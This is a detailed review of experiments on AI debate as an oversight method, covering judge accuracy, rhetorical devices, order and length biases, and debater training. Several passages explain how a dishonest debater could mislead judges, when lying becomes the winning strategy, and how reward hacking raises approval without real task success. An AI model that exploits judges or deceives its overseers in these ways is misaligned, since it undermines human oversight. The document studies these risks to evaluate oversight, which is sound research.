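In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views about it and half were sceptical of those views. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. A judge with sound general views can still get a particular claim wrong. For example, someone who believes in masks might reject the dataset's true claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

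Judges first said whether the claim was true and how confident they were. They then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, whom they could question, and answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The consultant argued for the correct answer about half the time. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
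|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% | 10 points (p < 0.01) |
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, but this difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13 for the interaction). The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general views had little effect on how they judged these claims.

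Sorting the sessions by whether the judge's first answer was right is therefore more informative. The published rates imply that both protocols corrected about 45% of wrong first answers. Debate's whole advantage came from overturning fewer right ones, 15% compared with 31% for consultancy.

When consultants disagreed with the judge, they corrected 75% of wrong answers and overturned 51% of right ones. An opponent seems to weaken persuasion in both directions, which helps on balance if most judges start out right. But if debate always corrected 45% of wrong answers and overturned 15% of right ones, it would raise accuracy only for judges who started below 75%. The rates would surely change with the difficulty of the claims, but judges who already do well may have little to gain.

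Debate also corrected confident judges less often. It corrected 62% of wrong answers when the judge's initial confidence was low, 50% when it was moderate and 33% when it was high. On average, though, debate did not move judges in either group further from the truth.

The debaters were told to persuade but had not been trained to win. They relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on emotional appeals, so the results provide little evidence about rhetorical tricks, which other experimenters have deliberately introduced. The two samples of judges also differed somewhat, since the average numbers of sessions per person imply that nearly all 68 people judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates.

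### People with a false picture of the topic

Carro, Mester and colleagues chose less familiar topics for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They picked ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes, and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subtopics of each. They also wrote a true and a false general statement about each development. The false general statement made the false specific ones more plausible. For example, someone who thinks no one has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement paired with it was that the government funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

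Participants chose between the general statements, then between the specific ones. Carro and colleagues called participants who chose the true general statement "grounded" and the rest "erroneous", and aimed for equal numbers of each. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters did not know what the judge believed. In consultancy, one copy defended an assigned statement.

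The team kept the responses of 507 people after exclusions, and the results tables cover 493 of them. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy. The p-values below compare answers before and after the debate or consultancy, except in the third row, where final accuracy is compared with chance. All are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Adjusted p |
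|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on another subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The second row starts below chance because its 45 erroneous judges chose the true specific statement only 20% of the time, while the 47 grounded judges chose it 61.7% of the time. A false general belief misled people more than a true one helped them. Luck probably also lowered the 20% figure, since erroneous judges in the other conditions started between 30% and 38%.

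The low start makes the 16-point rise harder to interpret. If some of the first answers were wrong guesses, accuracy would tend to rise when people answered again, even without a debate. No group answered twice without reading anything in between, so the experiment can't measure this effect directly. But the people in the last two rows also read a debate and answered alone before any discussion. Including them gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the true statement and 25 switching away from it. A rough 95% range for the gain is 5 to 16 points, so debate very probably helped, but by closer to 10 points than 16.

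It is less clear that debate helped people more than consultancy did. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of this for human judges, and a significant rise in one condition with no significant change in the other doesn't establish a difference between them. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, but the rough 95% range is −6 to 24 points. When all 324 debate judges are included, the gap is about ten points and the range is −2 to 22. Comparing changes in accuracy gives debate a clearer lead, of 2 to 36 points before any correction for multiple tests, but debate's unusually low starting accuracy contributes to that lead. The consultancy sample was also less balanced, with 48 grounded judges and 32 erroneous ones, and its participants earned less on average (£11.48 an hour against £16.93). The ten-point lead that Rahman and colleagues found is better evidence that debate beats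 a consultant who is wrong half the time.

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and high confidence after a debate was a fairly good sign that the judge was right. In a pooled sample of debate judges, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among those who gave a confidence of at least 85, just over a quarter of the sample.

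Debate helped erroneous judges most. Across the three groups that answered the same question twice, it raised their accuracy from 28% to 44%, although no single group's gain is significant after correction. Their accuracy was still below half, which gives a truth advantage of −0.12. With only 143 such judges, the true figure could be slightly above zero. If it is below zero, lying is the better strategy against a judge known to start with the false belief. Carro and colleagues also note that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results describe average cases, not the claims on which a debater could most easily mislead the judge.

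They suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because judges did about equally well when the final question was about a different subtopic. This is possible, since a judge who learns that Concorde carried passengers can use that fact to answer other questions. However, the 58.4% in that condition was not significantly above chance, and the range for the difference between the two kinds of debate was −15 to 13 points, so the experiment could have missed a large loss in transfer.

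No text was hidden, but these debates were mainly about facts that the debaters knew and the judge didn't. In the supersonic debate, one debater cited Concorde's commercial service from 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had no verified quotation to rely on and couldn't look it up. Debate may work better here than on hard mathematics because the judge only has to decide which report to believe. The answer key may contain errors, because no domain experts checked it. For example, it lists as true the claim that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on how complete an organ has to be.

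### Models with and without an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models. When the models were not assigned a belief, they had far more knowledge of the topics than the human judges did.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
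| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically reliable. The paper's title contrasts people with weaker models, but a judge who starts at 85% accuracy can't gain as many points as one who starts at 41%. GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the people when measured by the share of errors removed. Its errors fell by about 37%, from 30 to 19 in 198 debates, while the errors of the 92 people in the main debate condition fell by 28%.

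The team also tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge in consultancy, which lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Its final accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy. Sonnet 4 comes from the same developer as the debaters and may have been too close to them in ability to learn much, but this doesn't explain why its accuracy fell after it read two opposing arguments.

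The small open models favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The declines in the table come mainly from the debates in which the false side spoke first. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order. The small models' results therefore show that they judge debates unreliably, and are weaker evidence on whether false arguments are more convincing.

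Carro and colleagues then assigned the models beliefs to imitate the split among human judges. A prompt gave each model either the true or the false general statement as its prior belief and told it to respond "authentically from this perspective". The model had to base its verdict on this belief and the debate instead of its general knowledge, but could revise this belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

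| Judge | Told the true belief, before and after | Told the false belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4%, 93.4% | 13.1%, 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4%, 99.5% | 16.7%, 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9%, 94.9% | 17.7%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0%, 100% | 6.1%, 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0%, 100% | 3.5%, 20.2% |

Averaged over both beliefs, debate significantly improved GPT-4o, by seven points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by ten. GPT-5.2 was right after 90.4% of the debates when it had no assigned belief, but after only 5.6% of the same debates when it was assigned the false belief. It could evidently recognise the true side, so its verdicts under the false belief probably reflect how it interpreted its instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have found those instructions contradictory. This differs from the situation of people who hold a false belief,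 who don't already know the right answer and haven't been told to ignore it.

The researchers also tried to produce the belief by changing the open models' internal activations, with and without prompts. Debate did not significantly improve any of these models under any method.

Rahman and colleagues got a different result when they gave GPT-4o human-like personas. Each persona combined the age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one participant in their experiment. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, and people scored 70.1%. Knowing the judge's beliefs therefore didn't help the dishonest debater more than the honest one, though neither had been trained to exploit it.

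It isn't clear why a persona should improve accuracy, and the improvement doesn't mean that the model judged like the person it imitated. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Given how accurate the judges were, they would have agreed by chance about 58% of the time without a persona and 61% with one, so the persona slightly reduced agreement beyond chance. Experiments on persona judges are therefore a poor substitute for experiments on people with the same beliefs.

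### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues first tested group judging with people. They formed 72 groups, each combining the existing verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, and counted the majority verdict as the group's answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for people in any condition.

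Both rises are significant (p = 0.028), but they are differences between votes before and after debate, so they don't show that voting beats a single judge. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is close to the observed result. Weighted voting beat simple voting by two groups out of 72. Groups in which most people leaned the wrong way before the debate were still more often wrong than right after it, with 41.7% right under simple voting and 44.4% under weighted voting.

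Discussing the debate with one another didn't make people more accurate either. In one condition, two to four participants discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person discussed the debate with two language models, each arguing for one of the statements, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

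The model panels had three or seven judges with assigned beliefs. A majority of one was assigned the true belief in half of the panels and the false belief in the other half. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any procedure. This is weak evidence against larger juries, because the design fixed the balance of beliefs. A panel with four judges assigned the false belief and three assigned the true one is not much better placed than a panel split two to one. In real juries, extra members help because their errors are independent, as the theory of juries requires.

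Requiring panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Most of the loss came from panels that had started with a correct majority. Judges in these panels tended to conform. When no consensus was required, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority (p < 0.001).

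Minority judges who had been told the true belief also changed their answer more often than those who had been told the false one. In uniform panels of three, 25.8% of those told the true belief abandoned the correct answer, while 17.7% of those told the false belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The difference is not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.55 for three judges without forced consensus, and 0.22 in an analysis that accounts for the judges' confidence), but Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may be more persuasive among similar judges, which would be a problem for debate.

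Panels that mixed five models and several demographic personas showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of minority judges with the true belief gave it up, compared with 27.8% of those with the false one. The reversal is significant for panels of seven (p < 0.001) but not for panels of three. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas. Some of the added models may also have followed the false instruction less closely, which would make them easier to persuade of the truth.

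### When the belief comes from the AI system

A judge can also favour an answer because a usually reliable AI system gave it. Recchia and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation Bias*, but their main experiment tested one-sided assistance rather than debate.

Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each of two answers was correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

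GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without its suggestions and 73% with them, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.19). After twenty minutes of research per question, they were therefore no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. The suggestions may not have been good enough to help. On the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

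Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Some of them explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. That can be a sensible reason to become more confident. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that research turns up a contradiction for 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After a search that finds no contradiction, the chance that the answer is right is

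(0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 82%

After a search that finds an error, confidence falls to 43%. For wrong answers, 60% of searches find nothing and 40% find an error, so average confidence is 0.60 × 82% + 0.40 × 43%, or about 66%, below the starting 75%. Confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall on average if people know how often their searches miss errors. The rise that Recchia and colleagues observed suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding nothing, or that what they found about these twelve questions was misleading. Either confirmation bias or overestimating one's ability to research surgery or Lojban would explain giving too much weight to finding nothing.

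Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to a language model had outscored both the model and people working alone. On factual exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages than those who got it wrong, 4.5 on average against 5.6. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This would raise the combined score without anyone detecting the model's errors, and it would stop raising the score once the model knew everything the person did. The message counts might also differ because harder questions led to longer conversations.

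A preliminary experiment with 192 people came closer to debate. Each participant answered four questions from the same subjects after talking to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four (75%) correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read two model-written arguments, one for each answer, though neither argument replied to the other. Recchia and colleagues found that these participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments, but the difference was not significant overall.

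They did make participants less inclined to follow the model, and participants who had read them were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). This analysis was exploratory, and GPT-3.5 sometimes switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so the result should be replicated. Kenton and colleagues' model judges showed a similar pattern in open debate, but they also accepted slightly fewer right answers, a drop that did not appear in this study.

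## Debates with deliberately planted rhetorical devices

Even judges with no prior belief about the answer can respond to how a debater argues as well as to what the argument establishes. Most experiments can't separate these influences, because the debater with better evidence often also sounds more convincing. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* by producing several versions of the same debate, most of which contained a rhetorical device aimed at a known weakness in human judgement.

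### Four mysteries with known culprits

The Brown University team used four short detective puzzles with published solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had suspected most. In one puzzle, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a dinner party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The model arguing for the wrong suspect accused Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets.

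Each side first retold the case using facts that favoured it, then made its accusation, then rebutted the other side's accusation. Debaters were told not to invent facts. Judges read the debate but not the story, and couldn't question the debaters. They also had no verified quotations, unlike the judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues.

In the manipulated versions, one side used one of four devices in its accusation and rebuttal:

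- Anchoring: the debater presented one incriminating fact as the starting point and kept returning to it.
- Fallacies: the debater used one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as treating one event as the cause of another because it came first.
- Jargon: the debater described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language, for example by calling a discrepancy in a witness's account a "localized temporal inconsistency".
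- Length: the debater added another reason for its conclusion, with supporting facts.

Each of the four stories had one unmanipulated debate. For each of the four devices, it also had two versions with the device on the true side and two with the device on the false side. This gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online service. Each person judged one debate and received $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. The researchers excluded 29 people who read faster than 400 words a minute and two who couldn't say what the story was about, which left 369 in the analysis.

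Planting each device on both sides helps show whether it persuades judges or confuses them. If only false arguments contained devices and accuracy fell, the devices might have persuaded judges or just made the debates harder to follow. Confusion would lower accuracy whichever side used the device, while persuasion would lower it when the false side used the device and raise it when the true side did. On the project's web page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, the lead author describes the test as whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves from one side to the other.

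### The size of the shift

To measure the pull, Liu and colleagues modelled each judge's choice between the two speakers as

log-odds of choosing the first speaker = α + β*X*

Here *X* is 1 if the first speaker used a device, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. With the estimates α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, the first speaker has a 69.3% chance of winning when it uses the device and a 52.0% chance when its opponent does, a difference of about 17 percentage points. The reported shift towards the side that used the device is half of this difference, 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

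The devices helped the true and false sides about equally. The published counts imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the true side used a device and about 43% when the false side did. These effects cancelled out, so judges were right about as often in manipulated debates (51.5%, 153 of 297) as in unmanipulated ones (51.4%, 37 of 72). Overall accuracy was also 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

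How much a device adds to an ordinary argument is less clear. People chose the first speaker in 70.8% of the unmanipulated debates, 66.9% of those where the first speaker used a device, and 49.7% of those where the second speaker did. On these figures, devices helped only the second speaker, but the 70.8% is imprecise because it comes from only 72 people. The model's estimate of 61% is just inside its margin of error. The 17-point difference between the two kinds of manipulated debate doesn't depend on the unmanipulated figure.

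| Device | Shift towards the manipulated side, in points | 95% interval | Judges who identified the manipulated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |

No single device had a statistically significant effect. Only about 75 people judged each one, so the experiment would usually miss a true effect of 8.6 points. It also couldn't show whether some devices work better than others. Length had the largest estimated effect but is the least clearly manipulative device, because the longer argument contained an extra relevant reason. A judge who can't read the story has some justification for preferring two reasons to one.

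After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the device. Many seem to have been guessing, since 49% reported some bias in the unmanipulated debates, compared with 55% in the manipulated ones.

Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time (p = 0.014). Noticing a device may help people resist it, but judges answered the questions after giving their verdict, so they may have been more willing to call a side biased once they had rejected it. Those who identified the manipulated side were about as accurate as the others about the culprit (52% against 51%).

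### Selected debates and unanswered devices

The researchers measured the 8.6 points using only debates whose rhetorical devices had already worked on at least one language model. Before recruiting anyone, they showed each manipulated debate to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side, compared with the unmanipulated version, and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version.

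In the final set, the six models were right in 78% of verdicts when the true side used a device and 28% when the false side did. This is about three times the gap for people, but the researchers had selected the debates for their effect on these models, so the difference doesn't show that people are harder to manipulate.

Because of the selection, 8.6 points is probably too high an estimate for a device that a debater uses without testing it. A trained debater might exceed that figure, since it can try many more arguments during training and learn from the judge's verdicts.

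A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the device. To create a manipulated debate, the researchers rewrote only one side's accusation and rebuttal and kept the other side's original text. The opponent therefore couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, although debate relies on opponents to expose bad arguments. The experiment supports the conclusion that devices influence judges when nobody challenges them, but not Liu and colleagues' broader conclusion that presentation can influence judgements even when the other side can respond. An opponent who could respond might remove much of the effect, or might waste limited space on the device, as some honest debaters did in OpenAI's physics debates when they attacked their opponent's framework.

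The statistical analysis treats the 369 verdicts as independent, although they concern only four stories. This is less of a problem for the effect of the devices than for the effect of speaking order. Each device appeared equally often on both sides in every story, so an easy story can't produce the shift by itself. But the interval doesn't reflect uncertainty about how large the shift would be in other stories.

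One of the four, *The Missing Briefcase*, is also a weak test of whether judges can find the truth. An investigator has to work out which of several train porters is a famous thief. He clears one porter for forgetting a passenger's name and settles on another who is reserved and neatly dressed. One participant wrote that nothing really linked either porter to the theft and chose by instinct. The choice was wrong according to the answer key, but it was not unreasonable.

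### Speaking order or story difficulty

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). In unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference for the first speaker and say that their balanced design avoids confounding. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, but the order never changed within a story, so differences between the stories could also explain the gap.

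| Story | True side spoke | People's accuracy | Models right on the unmanipulated debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

The accuracy figures for people come from the 242 whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The true side spoke first in the two stories that people found easiest, so the difference could reflect speaking order, story difficulty or both. If order had no effect and the researchers had assigned it at random, there would have been a one-in-six chance of the true side speaking first in exactly those two stories. The p-value is very small because the test counts hundreds of judges, but only four stories bear on the effect of speaking order.

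The models' verdicts are weak evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. If the first two stories were easier, models should have done better on them too, but they were right in five of 12 verdicts on those stories and eight of 12 on the other two. Models chose the first speaker in nine of 24 verdicts, while people did so in 51 of 72. People may favour the first speaker when models don't, or people and models may find different stories difficult. The team preregistered a comparison of human and model judges but left it out of the paper.

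A new experiment could settle this by swapping the speakers. The texts would need little rewriting, because each side's rebuttal answers only the opponent's original accusation.

### The effect on the incentive to be honest

Even without devices, debaters in this experiment had almost no incentive to be honest, because judge accuracy of 51.4% gives a truth advantage of only 0.03. Using a device raised an honest debater's chance of winning from about 51% to 60%, and a dishonest debater's from about 49% to 57%. Training against these judges would therefore teach debaters to use devices whichever side they were on. That wouldn't by itself make lying more attractive, because the truth advantage would stay the same if both sides used devices and the effects cancelled. The experiment didn't test this, because no debate had devices on both sides.

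Rhetorical devices would put honesty at a lasting disadvantage only if they helped liars more or if honest debaters wouldn't use them. An honest debater can repeat its best fact or add a reason, but it can't use a fallacy and still argue soundly. If only the dishonest side uses a device, and the device shifts the log-odds as much as in this experiment, it multiplies the dishonest side's odds by 1.44. With judges as accurate as those in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest side's odds would fall from 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 to 3.64, and accuracy from 84% to 78%. The truth advantage would fall from 0.68 to 0.57, which still favors honesty.

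On questions where the honest side would otherwise win less than 59% of the time, one such device makes lying the better choice. The effect is therefore a serious problem when judges are nearly guessing, but a small one when they are usually right. Debaters might also combine devices. If four devices each multiplied the dishonest side's odds of winning by 1.44, accuracy would fall from 84% to 55%, but this probably overstates the drop because their effects are likely to overlap.

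### Order, length and authority in other experiments

The order in which sides speak or are listed often affects model judges' verdicts. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge debates from debate.org, a website whose users voted on the winner. They balanced one sample so that the last speaker had won half the debates. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker about 64% of the time. Both models also favoured the side listed second in the prompt's answer options.

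People may share the preference for the last speaker. In the original debate.org data, the last speaker won the human vote 67.5% of the time. Some of those wins may have been deserved, because the last speaker could answer everything the opponent had said. The detective debates, by contrast, appeared to favor the first speaker.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared debates in which models spoke in turn with debates in which they wrote simultaneously. The questions were moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Speaking in turn gave the second debater a significant advantage, because it could respond to what the first debater had just argued and its last statement went unanswered.

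In the detective debates, both rebuttals answered only the original accusations. This removed part of this advantage and may help explain why people there didn't favour the second speaker. Experimenters can correct for order in simultaneous debates by swapping the arguments and judging again. When debaters speak in turn, swapping the finished texts usually makes the exchange incoherent, because speaking order also changes what later speakers write, as *When Order Matters* (2026) points out about discussions between models.

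People and models both tend to prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken responses from AI systems, measured a length bias of 12.9% for people and 17.3% for model judges. The order of the responses made little difference to people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly favoured the one at the top. The effect of length isn't always large. In nearly 150,000 comparisons of written answers in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), model judges preferred the longer answer 53.7% of the time.

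The evidence from debates is similar. Crowdworkers in the first study by Parrish and colleagues slightly favoured longer arguments, and GPT-4-Turbo favoured them in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Length also seems to affect how well models evaluate arguments. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' rankings of arguments with those of a formal method based on which arguments support or attack one another. With basic instructions, the models' rankings were closest to the formal method's when arguments were short, but worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of length.

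There is less evidence about authority in debates. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey that Liu and colleagues used to choose their devices, lists model judges' tendency to trust references to books, websites or famous people. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of human and model judges that found weaknesses involving authority and formatting. Jargon is the device in the detective debates closest to an appeal to authority, but its effect on people wasn't significant, and testing jargon doesn't show what happens when a debater cites an impressive source that doesn't support the claim.

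*Faithful or Fabricated?* also cites a finding that model judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, while people did not. If this carries over to debates, an honest debater who admits doubt would be at a disadvantage before a model judge.

### Possible remedies

Limiting word counts and swapping the order of arguments can reduce the effects of length and order, but strict limits leave less room to explain a subtle error, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes. Liu and colleagues also suggest giving judges a checklist that makes them assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. They cite research in which, they say, such aids reduced variation between courtroom judges' verdicts. But greater agreement doesn't necessarily make judges more accurate, and the team didn't test a checklist in debates.

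Directing judges' attention to physical evidence is another untested suggestion. People who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of this difference comes from *The Diamond Necklace*, where dents in the carpet point to the thief. In that story, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, 63% of those who relied on it were right, compared with 76% of the others, and only three people relied on it in the other two stories. Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people from the rhetorical devices either, since they chose the manipulated side 69% of the time.

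Judges who said they were familiar with the rhetorical device in their debate chose the manipulated side just as often as those who didn't. Experience of judging or taking part in debates didn't reliably help either. Teaching people about rhetorical tricks may therefore not help much, but the judges reported their own familiarity and experience, and nobody received training in the experiment.

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might be better than a single judge's verdict. Khan and colleagues ran an experiment in which human judges were mostly right. Combining up to six of their verdicts, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy with debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

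A device that pulls every judge in the same direction is harder to correct by majority vote. If three independent judges are each right 43% of the time, as judges were in the detective debates where the false side used a device, their majority is right only 40% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges wouldn't have helped either, because those who rated their confidence six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time.

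## Debaters trained to win the judge's verdict

Liu and colleagues deliberately added rhetorical devices to their debates. A model trained with the judge's verdict as its reward could learn such devices on its own, because it can learn to exploit any systematic error in the judge's verdicts.

Some arithmetic shows the two ways in which a model can earn more. Suppose that it solves problems and that its reward is the judge's approval. Let *a* be the share of its solutions that are right, *t* the share of right solutions that the judge approves, and *f* the share of wrong solutions that the judge approves. The average reward is

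*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*

If *a* is 70%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 30%, the average reward is 0.72. The model can raise it by solving more problems, which increases *a*, or by making its wrong solutions look better, which increases *f*. If *f* rises to 80% and nothing else changes, the average reward becomes 0.87, although the model is no better at the task. Earning reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking, and judge hacking is one form of it.

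Supporters of debate hope that a trained opponent will keep *f* low by exposing wrong solutions, but the opponent may also lower *t* by making right solutions look wrong. Experiments without training can't show which effect is larger. Best-of-N selection only chooses among arguments that the model already writes. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in three of five pairings, but they leave its value during training outside the scope of their paper.

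### Training on hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described an early attempt to train debaters. The questions were about stories from QuALITY that the judge couldn't see. Two copies of a model based on Anthropic's Claude 2 each wrote one argument without reading the other's, because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, another version of Claude 2, on the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

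On 500 new questions, the judge was right 73.1% of the time before this training, 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%. Each of the first judge's figures is an average over debaters of different strengths, so the improvement seems to come from training the judge, which requires known answers. The debaters learned to win more often, but judges were not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Radhakrishnan suspects that the models of the time weren't capable enough to show such an effect.

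Arnesen, Rein and Michael had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, then left it unchanged while the debaters learned. Before this training, the judge gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half the consultants were defending wrong answers.

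The debater was a small model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates, then debated copies of itself. The researchers used a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to favor the better one in each. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's answer at the end of the debates that followed.

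The usual method records only which speech was better, whereas this variant also uses the size of the difference. For two speeches with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the judge ends up 70% confident after one speech and 50% confident after the other, the target is 80%. If the judge's confidence is 52% and 50%, the target is only 53%, so near ties have little influence on the training. The method also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

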